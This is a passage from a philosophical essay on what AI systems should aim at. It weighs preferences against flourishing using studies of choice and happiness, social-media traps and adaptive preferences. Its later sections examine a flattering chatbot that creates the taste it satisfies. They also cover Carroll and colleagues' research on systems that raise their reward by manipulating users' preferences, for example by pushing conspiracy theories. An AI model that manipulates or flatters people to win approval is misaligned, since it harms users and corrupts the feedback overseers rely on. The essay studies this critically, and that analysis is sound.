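Their main example is a study by Klingefjord and colleagues. In interviews with a language model, participants discussed how ChatGPT should help a Christian girl who is considering an abortion, and what they would pay attention to in choosing a reply. Some who had wanted to quote the Bible against abortion came to focus on whether the girl could talk to trusted mentors with more life experience. Participants then judged whether a person would become wiser by following one value rather than another in that situation, and the researchers combined these judgements to find which values ranked highest.

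The participants choose the values within limits the researchers set. A criterion counts as a value only if it matters to a choice for more than its usefulness, which excludes acquiring wealth, for instance. In a representative sample of Americans, 89% agreed that the process and the result were fair, even if their own value didn't win. This is good evidence that people would accept the method, but it doesn't show that the winning values are good for the girl. It also doesn't rule out that the model's questions led the participants towards those values.

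In *Positive Alignment*, Laukkonen, Krier and colleagues (2026) replace preferences with human flourishing as the target for AI systems. The team includes researchers at Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic. They compare a good AI system to a doctor who promotes health as well as treating disease. They think flourishing depends on pleasure, fulfilled desires, objective goods and virtue, so they don't choose between them. One measure they suggest is whether a user who gets help with a task also learns to do it alone.

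Laukkonen and colleagues want users and communities to decide what flourishing means for them, to guard against paternalism. One person could choose a system that simply follows instructions, and another could authorise a system to hold them to their long-term aims. They also want many institutions to oversee AI systems, so that no single company's view of the good life prevails. These safeguards protect people from having someone else's list of what is good imposed on them, but they bring the proposal back towards following considered preferences. Laukkonen and colleagues also ask when a system may resist what a user wants now for the sake of their longer-term flourishing, and accept that the question has no purely technical answer.

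Kazeev and Phan (2026), in *Align AI to Our Aspirations, Not Our Flaws*, are less willing to leave the content to users or negotiators. Negotiators who hold harmful values may agree on harmful norms. The paper cites a UNICEF estimate that about 80% of children aged 2 to 14 suffer violent discipline in a given month. Kazeev and Phan want developers to give every system the same minimum standard. The system should aim at competence, meaning that it solves the user's actual problem, while staying accurate, honest and lawful. Above that standard, it can adapt to different cultures, for example in how it weighs the family against the individual.

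They answer the charge that this standard is a product of Western culture by saying that each part rests on something other than popular opinion, with a system's accuracy judged against the facts and its competence by its results. Public benchmarks, audits and safety institutes would do the checking, and developers would publish the standard so that people could challenge it.

This is a useful defence of accuracy and honesty, but it doesn't establish everything Kazeev and Phan want. They count more than 130 jurisdictions where parents may lawfully hit their children at home. An accurate and honest system there would have to report the harm this does, but the standard doesn't clearly forbid it from advising a parent who doesn't mind that harm. They also say that the user's goal determines what counts as a good result, so the user's preferences still matter from the start.

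Most of these proposals take their content from what people value, choose or agree on, and none simply gives a machine a list like Reichlin's. Railton's objection is therefore a smaller problem for them than the question of who gets to decide.

### The quarrel, by what is good for the asker

An objective-list theorist who counts friendship as a good will usually favour the frank reply. It may save the friendship, it tells the asker something true about their conduct, and it leaves the decision to them. Reichlin thinks a person benefits when a friend defends them behind their back, because this keeps the friendship from being a sham. By the same reasoning, the asker damaged the friendship by telling everyone that their friend was unreliable, and this would be true even if the friend had never found out.

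The verdict depends on the friendship being worth saving. If the friend has let the asker down for years, the friendship may no longer be much of a good. On a hybrid theory, the asker also has to get something from it. If they have come to dread seeing her, they might still owe her an apology, but saving the friendship would not benefit them.

Kazeev and Phan would judge relationship advice by whether it helps to repair the relationship, not by whether the user liked it. That counts against the flattering reply, unless the user wants to end the friendship. But the chatbot must not lie to bring about a reconciliation. Saying that the friend is heartbroken might get the user to apologise, but the chatbot doesn't know whether she is.

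## Where choices and reported happiness disagree

If people always chose what made them happiest, a developer would build much the same system by following either their choices or their reports of happiness. Economists have tested how often the two differ by asking people about hypothetical jobs and colleges and by paying them to leave social media.

### Choosing against one's own forecast

In *What Do You Think Would Make You Happier?*, Benjamin, Heffetz and colleagues (2012) asked 2,699 people about imaginary decisions: patients in a doctor's waiting room in Denver, a representative sample of American adults, and students at Cornell. In one scenario, the respondent has two job offers. One pays $80,000 and allows about seven and a half hours of sleep a night. The other pays $140,000, but its unusual hours allow only about six. Most respondents said both which job they would choose and which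 would give them a happier life.

Across all the scenarios, the two answers matched 83% of the time. How often students chose against their own forecast depended heavily on the decision. (These figures leave out students who expected to be equally happy either way.)

| Decision | Students who chose what they expected to make them less happy | Their usual choice |
|---|---|---|
| Apple or orange | 5% | No clear pattern |
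| Going home for Thanksgiving or saving the airfare | 17% | Saving the airfare |
| More sleep or higher pay | 24% | Higher pay |
| A highly selective college or a more sociable one | 25% | The selective college |
| Following a passion or a practical career | 38% | The practical career |

The mismatches followed a pattern. When asked about sleep and pay, 23% of students expected to be happier with more sleep but would take the money, while only 1% did the opposite. In all seven scenarios that set money against something else, such as time or friends, respondents favoured money more when choosing than when predicting their happiness.

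To find out what else mattered to the students, the researchers asked them how each option would affect eleven other parts of life. Expected happiness was by far the best predictor of choice. With the other ratings held constant, a one-point rise in expected happiness on a seven-point scale went with a 0.46-point rise on the six-point choice scale. The corresponding rise was 0.12 points for a sense of purpose, 0.08 each for control over one's life and the family's happiness, and 0.06 for social status. Expected happiness alone explained 38% of the variation in choices, and adding the other eleven ratings raised this only to 41%. For the choice between a passion and a career, though, adding those ratings raised the share explained from 24% to 37%.

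These people may be making a mistake. The psychologist Christopher Hsee and his colleagues have argued that people who are trying to be sensible give too much weight to things they can count, such as pay, and too little to how they will feel. Or they may want more than happiness, and knowingly give some of it up for their family or their purpose in life.

The survey supports the second reading. Even if respondents were wrong about what would make them happy, that can't explain why they chose against their own forecast. Only 7% of the students said that any such choices were mistakes, though 23% thought they would regret them. Weakness of will doesn't explain the pattern either, because things other than happiness still mattered when Benjamin and colleagues asked people what they would want themselves to choose instead of what they would choose. In a pilot question, some respondents preferred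 a world with expanded freedoms for women although they expected to be happier in a world without that expansion, and they outnumbered those who did the reverse.

This evidence isn't conclusive, because someone who overrates money will probably not see that as a mistake. The choices were also hypothetical, and asking the same person both questions may have encouraged different answers. When separate groups answered the two questions, the average gap between choice and predicted happiness fell from 10.8 percentage points to 7.4.

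Even if the second reading is right, people may not be choosing what is best for themselves. A student who takes a dull job to support her parents, for example, may be making a sacrifice.

### Students who would pay to close TikTok

People can also choose a product they wish did not exist. In an experiment reported in *When Product Markets Become Collective Traps* (December 2025), Bursztyn, Handel and colleagues asked American college students to put a price on leaving TikTok or Instagram for four weeks.

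The students had a reason to answer honestly. A series of offers narrowed down the smallest payment each would accept to leave, and the researchers told them that a computer would draw an offer for one randomly selected student at their university. If the offer was above that student's minimum, the student would leave and receive the amount drawn. Otherwise the student would stay and receive nothing. Overstating the minimum therefore couldn't raise the payment, but it could make a student miss an offer she would have liked. Suppose she would leave for $50 but asks for $80. If the computer draws $100, she gets $100 either way. If it draws $60, she stays and receives nothing, although she would have preferred to take the $60 and leave.

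*Product market traps in social media* (2026), a policy brief by the same researchers, gives the published averages for TikTok. Users required $55 to leave by themselves, but $39 if the researchers also paid the other participating students on campus to leave. Users would pay $24 to have the accounts of all participating students closed, including their own. This average rose to $43 when it included students who did not use TikTok.

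The results for Instagram were less extreme. In the researchers' November 2024 manuscript, which has the same TikTok figures, Instagram users had to be paid $47 to leave on their own but would pay $6 for everyone to leave. About 60% of TikTok users and 46% of Instagram users would pay something for everyone to leave their platform.

These figures imply that a student can use TikTok rationally and still wish it didn't exist. If a campus without TikTok counts as zero, the average user is at −$24 when everyone uses it. Quitting while everyone else stayed would cost that user another $55, for a total of −$79. Using TikTok is therefore better for that user than quitting alone, but worse than having nobody on campus use it. A simple agreement to quit would also be unstable, because the average user still required $39 to quit even when the others were leaving.

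A record of who uses TikTok can't show this, because no student can choose a campus without TikTok. Similarly, Norma's equal splits didn't show whether she would rather someone else divided the money.

Students most often mentioned a fear of missing out when asked why they still used a platform they wished did not exist. Some may have offered to pay because they dislike technology companies or other people's phone habits. To test this, Bursztyn and colleagues ran the same experiment on navigation apps such as Google Maps. Users valued those apps less when everyone would lose them, but on average they still wanted the apps to exist. The TikTok result therefore doesn't seem to be explained by a general dislike of phones or a quirk of the method.

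The averages don't describe all students, because only 57% of the TikTok users and 46% of the Instagram users whom the researchers approached agreed to take part. Those who refused probably valued the platforms more, but even among the Instagram users who refused, 39% said they would prefer a world without Instagram. The general shutdown was also less certain than the individual offer, because it would go ahead only if two-thirds of the students at a university joined. Participants in the Instagram study put the chance of that at about 45%.

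Social media may not be the only such product. Bursztyn, Fasnacht and colleagues (2026), in *Non-User Externalities*, surveyed people about 25 product markets and found that products often make life worse for non-users, which pressures non-users to start using them.

These findings undermine the inference from a product's popularity to its benefits, since a company could gain users by making life worse for people without accounts. They do not refute the view that welfare consists in getting what one wants, because the researchers discovered the trap by asking students to choose.

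### A month without Facebook

Benjamin's respondents predicted their happiness and Bursztyn's students put a price on leaving, but *The Welfare Effects of Social Media* (Allcott, Braghieri and colleagues, 2020) measured how people felt after they had left. A randomly chosen group of users deactivated Facebook for the four weeks before the 2018 US midterm elections. They spent more time with friends and family, and more time watching television alone. They knew less about the news, held less polarised political views, and reported higher well-being than those who stayed on Facebook.

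Before the experiment, the median user wanted $100 to leave Facebook for a month. In *Social media, wasting time, and product traps*, a chapter of the *World Happiness Report*, the legal scholar Cass Sunstein (2026) estimates that users who had just spent a happier month without Facebook still wanted about $86 to leave for another. He asks why anyone should need payment to go on feeling better.

He offers several explanations. People may have adjusted only a little from the price they gave before. The improvement may have been too small for them to notice, or they may not have connected it with leaving Facebook. They may have disliked being the only ones among their friends who had left. Or they may want things that questions about mood don't measure, such as political knowledge and contact with friends. If either of the first two explanations is right, $86 is a poor guide to what would be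 good for them, but if the last is right, it may be a fair price for something they value.

The way researchers ask for a price also matters. In Sunstein's survey of Americans, the median Facebook user would pay $5 a month to use the site but would demand $99 a month to stop. The ratio is about 20 to 1, compared with 2.3 to 1 for the coffee mugs in the experiment by Kahneman and his colleagues. Sunstein suspects that some people offered little because they see their time on Facebook as wasted, and others because they objected to paying for something free. Neither price is a safe measure of how much Facebook benefits its users. The students' offers to pay for a shutdown are harder to dismiss on these grounds, because attachment to what they have would make them demand more money to give it up, not offer money to lose it.

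A much larger experiment found a smaller benefit from leaving. Allcott, Gentzkow and colleagues (2025), in *The Effect of Deactivating Facebook and Instagram on Users’ Emotional State*, recruited 19,857 Facebook users and 15,585 Instagram users before the 2020 presidential election. The researchers offered $150 to a random 27% of participants to leave for six weeks, and $25 to the rest to leave for only the first week, so that everyone experienced deactivation. At the end, participants reported how often they had felt happy, depressed or anxious in the past four weeks.

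Those who left Facebook for the full six weeks scored 0.060 standard deviations (a measure of how widely scores spread out) better on an index of the three answers. If the scores follow a bell curve, an improvement of this size would move someone from the middle to just above 52% of people. The improvement for Instagram was 0.041, which missed the researchers' planned threshold for statistical significance after they adjusted for testing many outcomes. For comparison, the average psychological treatment in one review improved emotional state by 0.27 standard deviations.

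Allcott and colleagues also tracked some participants' phone use. Those who left Instagram spent all the time they saved on other apps, and those who left Facebook spent most of it that way. The experiment therefore compared these platforms mainly with other uses of a phone rather than with life offline. It also took individuals off a platform that their friends were still using, so it could not measure how they would feel if everyone left.

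Other research is less favourable to taking a break. PsyPost's *Taking a break from social media does not improve mental health* reports on a review that combined past experiments and found no significant effect on good mood, bad mood or life satisfaction. The Association for Psychological Science describes four studies of young adults in which limiting screen time did not produce the benefit found earlier.

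The benefit of leaving Facebook is probably real but small, at least for people like those who took part. The demand for payment is then less puzzling, because an improvement most people would hardly notice could easily be worth less to them than news of a cousin's baby. A hedonist can still object that people are accepting slightly worse moods in exchange for the news, but the experiments don't show that this is a mistake.

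### An impulsive self and a reflective one

TikTok users in a trap may know exactly what they are doing. People also choose badly without pressure from others. *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want* (Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan, 2022) introduces a mathematical model of what happens online with the example of a party guest who eats nearly a whole bowl of crisps without meaning to. A host who sees the nearly empty bowl might refill it, although the guest was hoping that somebody would take it away.

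In the model, a user has two selves. The reflective self decides whether to open an app based on how it expects the visit to go. Once the user is scrolling, the impulsive self reacts first to each item. If the item appeals to it, the user automatically moves on to the next one. The reflective self gets a chance to stop only when an item doesn't appeal to the impulsive self.

Suppose each item is worth v to the reflective self while it is still interested, and costs W in time the user could have spent on something else. After each item, the reflective self wants another with probability q, so it is interested for 1/(1 − q) items on average. After that, it gains nothing more from the app, but the impulsive self keeps the user scrolling past each item with probability p. This adds p/(1 − p) unwanted items on average, each costing W. If the user opens the app,

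Expected length of visit = 1/(1 − q) + p/(1 − p)

Expected benefit = (v − W)/(1 − q) − pW/(1 − p)

Let v be 2, W be 1 and q be 0.8. The user then wants five items and gains 1 from each. If the company gradually makes its content harder to stop watching, p rises and everything else stays the same.

| Chance that impulse keeps the user scrolling (p) | Items per visit | Benefit to the reflective self |
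|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5 | 5 |
| 0.5 | 6 | 4 |
| 0.75 | 8 | 2 |
| 0.8 | 9 | 1 |
| 0.9 | 0 | 0 (the user stays away) |

The company sees visits grow from five items to nine, while the user's benefit falls from 5 to 1. At p = 0.9, opening the app would lead to nine unwanted items and a net loss of 4, so the reflective self never opens it, which looks to the company like an enthusiastic user suddenly quitting.

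Longer visits can also mean that users benefit more. If the company made its content more interesting, so that q rose to 0.875 with p still at 0, the user would view eight items and gain 8. A visit of eight items could therefore give the user a benefit of 8 or 2, and the company can't tell which from the visit's length. Kleinberg and colleagues assume that the company wants only to help its users, but it still harms them if it treats time spent as a measure of benefit.

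Appealing to impulse isn't always bad either, since content that is hard to put down may also be better. Suppose v rises with p according to v = 2 + 0.8p. The user's benefit is 5 when p is 0, rises to 6 when p is 0.5, and falls back to 5 when p is 0.75. Visits get longer throughout this range. A company that maximised their length would push p to about 0.9, where visits average more than 13 items and the user gains nothing.

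The model shows that time spent can mislead, but not how often it does on a real platform. It assumes that the reflective self decides when to open the app and accurately predicts how a visit will go. Under these assumptions, opening the app is better evidence than continuing to scroll, because it shows that the user expects some benefit. That evidence is weaker too if people often open apps on impulse.

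### Which choices should count

Someone who wants to follow people's choices can answer that the system should give some choices more weight than others. Watching a tenth video would count for little, deciding to open the app for more, and a student's vote on whether TikTok should exist on campus for more still. This seems sensible, but it comes close to following corrected preferences. It also requires a normative assumption of the kind Armstrong and Mindermann described, because behaviour alone doesn't show that the reflective self represents the whole person. Kleinberg and colleagues make that assumption at the start.

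The model gives no weight to the impulsive self's enjoyment, which a hedonist has reason to question. Suppose each unwanted item gives a moment of pleasure worth 1, equal to the value of the time it takes. The three extra items at p = 0.75 then do the user no net harm, and the benefit is 5 instead of 2. Whether that pleasure counts depends on what welfare is, which the company could not determine even with perfect data on both selves.

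The same is true of the students who would choose a practical career over their passion. A hedonist would say this choice makes their lives worse, if their forecasts are right. A desire theorist would ask whether they want the career for its own sake or only for the money and status it brings. An objective-list theorist might value the achievement but consider the status worthless. A developer who recommends fruit can avoid this dispute, since only 5% of students would choose a fruit they expected to enjoy less. But a developer whose chatbot gives career advice has to decide what it should do for a student who expects the chosen career to make them less happy.

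## Whether preferences shaped by hardship or pressure still count

A student who chooses a practical career over her passion may have stopped wanting to pursue that passion because she knew she couldn't afford to. In *Sour Grapes*, Elster (1983) asks why people's wants should determine what they get if people adjust their wants to what they can get.

In the fable, a hungry fox can't reach some ripe grapes and decides that they are sour. A utilitarian who aims to satisfy wants would see no loss in keeping the grapes from him, since he doesn't want them. But he stopped wanting them only because he couldn't have them, so his preference is a poor reason for keeping them from him. Elster calls preferences that people form by adjusting to their options "adaptive preferences".

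If the fox only has a false belief about the grapes, tasting one would correct it, just as Fred would change his mind on hearing that the diamond is in box B. A fox who has really stopped liking grapes is a harder case, because no fact would make him like them again.

### Contented people in bad conditions

Sen (1985), in *The Standard of Living*, imagines someone who is poor, exploited, overworked and ill, but whom religion, propaganda or cultural pressure has made satisfied with their lot. He doesn't believe that this person is doing well just because they are satisfied.

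In *Women and Human Development*, Nussbaum (2000) describes a survey that Sen uses as evidence, which a public health institute carried out near Calcutta in 1944, the year after the Bengal famine. Among widowers, 45.6% rated their health as "ill" or "indifferent", but only 2.5% of widows did, although widows tended to be especially deprived of food and health care. Sen thinks the widows complained less because they had quietly accepted their deprivation. He is assuming that these widows were in poor health, as widows generally were, but the gap is too large to dismiss easily.

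Nussbaum also describes women she met in India. Jayamma worked at a brick kiln that paid women less than men for heavier work and denied them promotion. She didn't protest, and she saw nothing wrong with her husband spending his earnings on himself while she supported the children. In a desert area of Andhra Pradesh, Nussbaum talked with severely malnourished women whose village had no reliable clean water. Until a government programme reached them, they did not consider themselves malnourished or their conditions unhealthy. Afterwards they demanded clean water, electricity and a health visitor, and they would not have chosen to go back.

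The problem also arises when someone creates a desire and then satisfies it, as in Parfit's example of an addictive drug that gives no pleasure. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's version, going without the drug causes quite severe suffering, so an addict has a good reason to take each dose. It is much less plausible that the person who gave the first injection did the addict a favour.

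### What a test has to explain

A preference can't be dismissed just because it has causes the person didn't choose, since every preference has such causes. Nussbaum makes a similar point against Brandt, who thought that dwelling on the facts would remove aversions people had picked up from their culture, such as a horror of collecting garbage. She replies that a child with no cultural teaching might also lack an aversion to cruelty or a passion for justice.

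A good test should therefore discount Jayamma's acceptance of low pay and the addict's craving, but keep a hatred of cruelty learned from parents and sensible adjustments, such as a child giving up the wish to fly like a bird. It should also explain how the two groups differ, because otherwise it only lists wants that the person applying it dislikes.

### How the preference arose

Elster identifies adaptive preferences by how they form, which is without the person's control or awareness. LibreTexts' *The capability approach and adaptive preferences* describes the process as an unconscious reaction to the pain of wanting something out of reach. Elster contrasts these preferences with autonomous ones, which a person has chosen or at least endorsed after reflection. Someone who deliberately trains herself to want less is not adapting in this sense, and neither is someone who has learned from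 experience. Elster thinks that learning is usually hard to reverse, whereas a person who prefers the city when in the city and the country when in the country is only adapting.

Nussbaum objects that this rules out too much. As a child she wanted to be the best opera singer in the world, and like most people with such dreams, she gave it up when she saw what she could achieve. Nobody would call that a misfortune, though she, like the fox, stopped wanting something because she couldn't have it.

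On her reading, the test also misses many people it ought to protect, because it applies only to those who once wanted something and gave it up. A woman who has been accustomed to unequal treatment all her life may never have wanted anything else. Elster treats one person's deliberate manipulation of another as a separate problem, so his account does not cover Parfit's injection.

Colburn (2011), in *Autonomy and Adaptive Preferences*, instead attributes the problem to covert influence, where the person is necessarily unaware of the true explanation for their preference. The fox could hardly keep finding the grapes sour if he realised that he did so only because he couldn't reach them. But an adult can acknowledge that she stopped wanting to fly because people have no wings, and still not want to fly.

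Testing for covert influence works well in the flying and opera cases. But Jayamma knew that her wages weren't going to change and saw no point in longing for more, and Parfit tells his addict exactly what the injection will do. If neither influence is hidden, both preferences pass the test. Colburn could accept this result, because he leaves open whether freedom from covert influence is enough to make a preference a person's own.

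### Endorsement and the regress

Sumner required a person's satisfaction to be both informed and their own. One way to apply the second condition is to tell people how they came to want something and ask whether they still endorse wanting it. Parfit's addict would probably say no. Most adults would be content to have stopped wanting to fly, and people who learned kindness from their parents are usually glad they did.

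Heathwood considers a similar proposal, that only the desires people want to have contribute to their welfare. He objects that animals can't think about their desires, and some people who live in the moment never do, yet their lives are not worthless. A defender could reply by discounting only the desires a person would reject. A dog rejects none of its desires, so all of them would count.

Jayamma is a harder case for either version. Suppose she learns that she accepts her wages because of her upbringing, and replies that a good woman doesn't complain. She is judging her preference by a standard that came from the same upbringing. If we ask whether she endorses that standard, she has to judge it by another, and we can ask where that one came from too. Wherever we stop, some standard remains unexamined. It doesn't help if her standards all support one another, because a thorough upbringing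 can instil the whole set. Mill thought the education of women in his day did this, by teaching them from their earliest years that the ideal woman submits.

Pressure can also shape a person's rejection of a preference. A man whose family taught him to despise homosexuality may reject his own attraction to men, but that hardly shows the attraction isn't really his.

The regress applies to everyone, so it doesn't show that Jayamma's wants are less her own than a philosopher's. The women in Andhra Pradesh learned to want clean water from a government programme, and Nussbaum notes that critics accuse feminists who challenge women's existing preferences of brainwashing them. People's endorsement of a preference can't establish whether it should count unless we already have some reason to trust the standards they use. That reason has to come from something other than endorsement, such as a view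 about which kinds of teaching are fair or about what is good for people.

### Wider options

Another test is whether the person would still have the preference if they had more options and knew what those options were like. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes an orphan who began training as a monk as early as possible. Somebody offers him work as a cook or a gardener outside the monastery, but he has no idea what either life is like and chooses to stay. His choice would count for more if he had first spent a year working as a gardener.

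This test gives the right answer in Andhra Pradesh, where the women were no longer content after the programme. It probably works for Jayamma too, since she would presumably take equal pay if the kiln offered it.

Discounting preferences that would change with a person's options works less well when the person has adjusted sensibly. Someone who gave up on opera and is happy in a local choir might leave at once if she woke up with a great voice, but that is no reason to doubt that she is happy there. Elster describes a person who prefers the city when living in the city and the country when living in the country. Under this rule, neither preference would count.

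Trying an option can also create a desire for it. Most people who have never taken Parfit's drug would rather avoid it, but they would lose that preference after a week of injections. To get the right answer, we have to leave the drug out of the options that people try. We can't exclude it just because trying it would change what they want, since a year in the garden might also change what the monk wants. We have to decide that the drug damages people and the garden educates the monk, which is the kind of judgement we were using the test to make.

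### Judging what the preference is for

Nussbaum concludes that no test of how people form preferences will work without an account of what is good for them. Elster is interested in how feudalism stopped people from aspiring to political equality. Nussbaum thinks this differs from giving up on professional basketball because people have a right to political equality but not to a basketball career. She would therefore discount a preference that leads someone to accept the lack of a central good such as nutrition, bodily safety or fair treatment at work.

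She still gives people's desires some weight. She cares that the women in Andhra Pradesh are happy with the changes, because she thinks respecting people includes respecting what they strive for.

Her test deals well with Jayamma, the malnourished women and the child who wants to fly. Its weakness is that it ignores how a preference was formed. Suppose a company secretly hypnotised its customers into loving vegetables. The preference would pass because it is for something good, but anyone who objects to how Parfit's addict acquired a craving will probably object to this too. The test can also be too strict. A nun who has given up marriage and wealth after years of thought lacks things that most people consider part of a good life. Nussbaum avoids condemning the nun by asking whether people have the opportunity for a good, and leaving them free not to use it.

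The test also makes adaptation less important. If malnutrition is bad for a woman whatever she wants, it is bad for her whether or not she has adapted to it. Objective-list theorists can accept this, but desire theorists can't use the test, because it relies on goods that don't depend on desire.

The philosopher Serene Khader also judges preferences by whether they fit with a flourishing life. According to Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews' *Adaptive Preferences and Women's Empowerment*, she opposes views, including Nussbaum's, that she thinks portray women as mere victims of backward cultures. She wants anyone who intervenes to treat oppressed people as agents choosing reasonably among the few options they have.

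### In defence of adjusting

Elster opens his chapter with La Fontaine's version of the fable of the fox and the grapes, which ends with the question of whether the fox was better off not complaining. People often are better off giving up an impossible aim, because they avoid frustration and have more energy for what they can get. Jayamma had children to feed, and years of longing for a promotion she would never get at the kiln might only have made her miserable. If she thought it over and was glad to have adjusted, it would be hard to call her irrational, even though her options were still bad.

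Baber (2017) argues in *Is Utilitarianism Bad for Women?* that critics have confused preferring something with desiring it. A poor woman may feel no desire for better conditions and still prefer them, in the sense that she ranks them above her own. On this account, her silence doesn't show that she prefers the conditions she has. Her preference for better ones is unsatisfied, so a preference theory can explain why she is badly off and give a reason to change the institutions that hold her back. Baber's reply fits the women in Andhra Pradesh well, who were glad of clean water once they knew about it. It doesn't help with a woman who has learned to rank obedience above equality and would turn equality down.

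People often make a similar mistake about women who stay with violent husbands. *Adaptive Preferences*, a survey of what ordinary people think about such a case, contrasts two groups of theories. Some hold that a woman who accepts abuse must be irrational, lack autonomy or be acting against her own identity. Others hold that accepting it can be a sound response to her alternatives. Vasanti, another of the women Nussbaum met, stayed in an abusive marriage for years but always thought the abuse was bad. Her staying reflected what she thought of her other options, and it would have been wrong to infer that she didn't mind the violence.

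Defenders of such preferences also worry that if officials may set aside any want shaped by hardship, they will mostly set aside the wants of poor and oppressed people, who already have the least say. Privileged people adapt too. Nussbaum remarks that they get used to being pampered and may be unusually discontented when it stops. A fair test would have to correct for their complaints as well as for the widows' lack of complaint.

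This is a strong reason to ask people before overruling them, but it doesn't make an adapted preference good evidence of welfare. A widow who says her health is fine should decide for herself whether to see a doctor, but her answer doesn't justify closing the clinic.

### The tests compared

| Case | How it arose | Endorsement | Wider options | What it is for |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The fox loses his taste for grapes | Does not count | Counts if he is glad to have lost it | Does not count if he would eat grapes within reach | Counts, since grapes are not a central good |
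| Jayamma accepts lower pay | May count, if she never wanted more or knows why she doesn't | Counts if her upbringing taught her to approve | Does not count if she would take equal pay | Does not count |
| Parfit's addict craves the drug | Needs a separate rule about manipulation | Does not count if the addict wishes to be rid of it | Does not count if the addict would take a painless cure | Depends on whether dependence is bad in itself |
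| An adult no longer wants to fly | Does not count for Elster, counts for Colburn | Counts | Does not count if they would use wings | Counts |
| Parents teach a child to hate cruelty | Counts, unless the teaching was covert | Counts, by standards the parents may also have taught | Probably counts | Counts |

Nussbaum's test gives the most plausible answers overall, but it needs an account of what is good for people, and a complete account would leave much less need to consult their preferences. The other tests are most useful for finding specific faults. If a preference disappears once the person learns where it came from or tries something else, that is a reason to reconsider whether satisfying it benefits them, though a preference may also survive because their upbringing instilled it so deeply.

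### A taste for flattery

Suppose the person who quarrelled with a friend has spent six months talking to a flattering chatbot. They now enjoy its replies, find frank ones unpleasant, and press the thumbs-up more often than they did at first.

A taste for flattery created by a chatbot is unlike the fox's case, because frank advice was available all along. It is closer to Parfit's, since the chatbot satisfies the taste it creates. But flattery is pleasant and Parfit's drug is not, so a hedonist will count the enjoyment as a benefit and ask what harm follows. The harm may be very small when the chatbot praises a bad poem, but a user may lose a friend if praise stops them from apologising.

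The asker may enjoy the replies because they believe the chatbot has recognised something special in them. If they stopped enjoying the replies after learning that it praises nearly everyone, Colburn would have good reason to call the influence covert. If they still enjoyed them, that would be some evidence in favour of their taste for such replies. It would be weaker evidence if the chatbot had also persuaded them that real friends never criticise, because they would then be judging the taste by a standard that came from the chatbot too. A month of frank replies would give them something to compare the praise with, though it might change their taste again.

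The chatbot may have created the taste it now satisfies, so the increase in approval does not show that the asker is better off than six months ago. A developer can accept this without deciding that the taste is worthless or making the chatbot suddenly blunt. Someone used to praise may be hurt by its absence, just as an addict suffers without a dose, so a gentle reply may be kinder for now even if creating the taste did them no good. The developer could tell the asker how the chatbot came to answer as it does, offer frank replies as well, and let them choose which to read.

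## What a system gains by changing the preferences that score it

The flattering chatbot won more approval after six months partly because the asker had come to like flattery. Such a change can happen without anyone planning it. If developers train a system to maximise approval over a long period, and its actions affect what people approve of, it may score highly by making people easier to please. Russell warned of this and later helped work out when it happens. In *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024) ask which version of a person's preferences should be used to score a system that can change them.

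### Letting the scorer change

Computer scientists usually describe a system that acts over time as a Markov decision process. The process has a set S of states the world can be in, a set A of actions, a transition function T that gives the probability of each next state, and a reward function R that gives each step a number. A policy is a rule for choosing actions, and the best policy has the highest expected total reward over H steps, where H is called the horizon. R stays the same throughout.

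A Dynamic Reward Markov decision process, or DR-MDP, adds the person. It consists of ⟨S, Θ, A, T, R_θ⟩, where Θ is the set of "cognitive states" the person can be in. The transition function becomes

T(s_{t+1}, θ_{t+1} | s_t, θ_t, a_t)

so an action a_t can change the world, the person or both. Each cognitive state θ has its own reward function R_θ, and two versions of the same person can therefore give the same step different scores.

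A person's cognitive state includes everything that affects their judgement, such as moods, beliefs and preferences. Carroll and colleagues define a person's reward function as whatever the best current reward-learning method would produce if applied to that person at that moment. By this definition, being tired or misinformed may change someone's reward function. This is an odd way to talk about values, but it is close to what a system trained on ratings has to work with.

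### Bob and the conspiracy theories

In the main example, a system can show Bob conspiracy theories, which turns him into a conspiracy theorist, or do nothing, which leaves him in his original state or returns him to it. Bob scores the two actions differently depending on whether he is a conspiracy theorist at the time.

| Who is scoring | The system does nothing | The system shows conspiracy theories |
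|---|---|---|
| Bob as he is | +10 | −100 |
| Bob as a conspiracy theorist | −100 | +100 |

Suppose the system maximises what Carroll and colleagues call real-time reward, in which the person scores each step as they are at that step:

Σ R_{θ_t}(s_t, a_t, s_{t+1}), summed from t = 0 to H − 1

The system earns 10 points for each step in which it does nothing. It loses 100 points the first time it shows Bob a conspiracy theory, because he still has his original preferences when he sees it. It earns 100 points for each later one, because Bob is now a conspiracy theorist and scores it as one.

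| Steps | Total for doing nothing | Total for influencing Bob at every step |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | −100 |
| 2 | 20 | 0 |
| 3 | 30 | 100 |
| 10 | 100 | 800 |

From the third step onwards, the system gets a higher score by influencing Bob's preferences. More accurate data about his preferences would not help, because the scores are already the ones he would really give at each step.

No policy is best under both of Bob's reward functions. Bob now wants the system never to show him conspiracy theories, even if he becomes a conspiracy theorist, but if he did become one, he would want it always to show them. Carroll and colleagues call such a case "normatively ambiguous", because there is no best policy until somebody decides which reward function counts.

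They also define influence precisely. A policy influences a person if it changes the probabilities of their future preferences, compared with a policy of doing nothing. A training objective creates an influence incentive if every best policy under it influences the person. The definition includes unintended side effects. For example, an objective of acting as randomly as possible would create an influence incentive if random actions happened to alter people's preferences.

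### Scoring by the person at the start

An obvious fix is to score the system only by the original Bob's preferences. The system then gains nothing by changing his preferences, and if he starts out with the original ones, the best policy is to leave him alone.

But Bob might already be a conspiracy theorist when the developers learn his preferences. The best policy is then to keep feeding him conspiracy theories. If he somehow became his old self, the system would make him a conspiracy theorist again, because the preferences it learned score that at +100, whatever Bob now thinks of it. Carroll and colleagues call this reward lock-in. Learning his preferences again every few months may not solve the problem, since he will probably want to stay in the state the system has kept him in. Similarly, if a user at first approves of his own unhealthy habits of thought, a therapy chatbot could keep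 encouraging them after he would otherwise have begun to question them.

A system that scores outcomes by a person's original preferences can also cause that person to stop holding them. In an example adapted from Parfit, Derek's greatest ambition is to be a poet, even if it won't make him happy. He isn't pursuing it, but an AI assistant could motivate him to. Once he becomes a poet, he hates the life and scores each step of it at −10. An assistant that scores by the original Derek's preferences will still push him into poetry and keep him there for as long as it can.

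Respecting Derek's ambition doesn't seem foolish in itself, and people often stick with something hard because they once resolved to. But giving no weight to the poet's objections, however long they last, seems wrong.

### Long and short horizons

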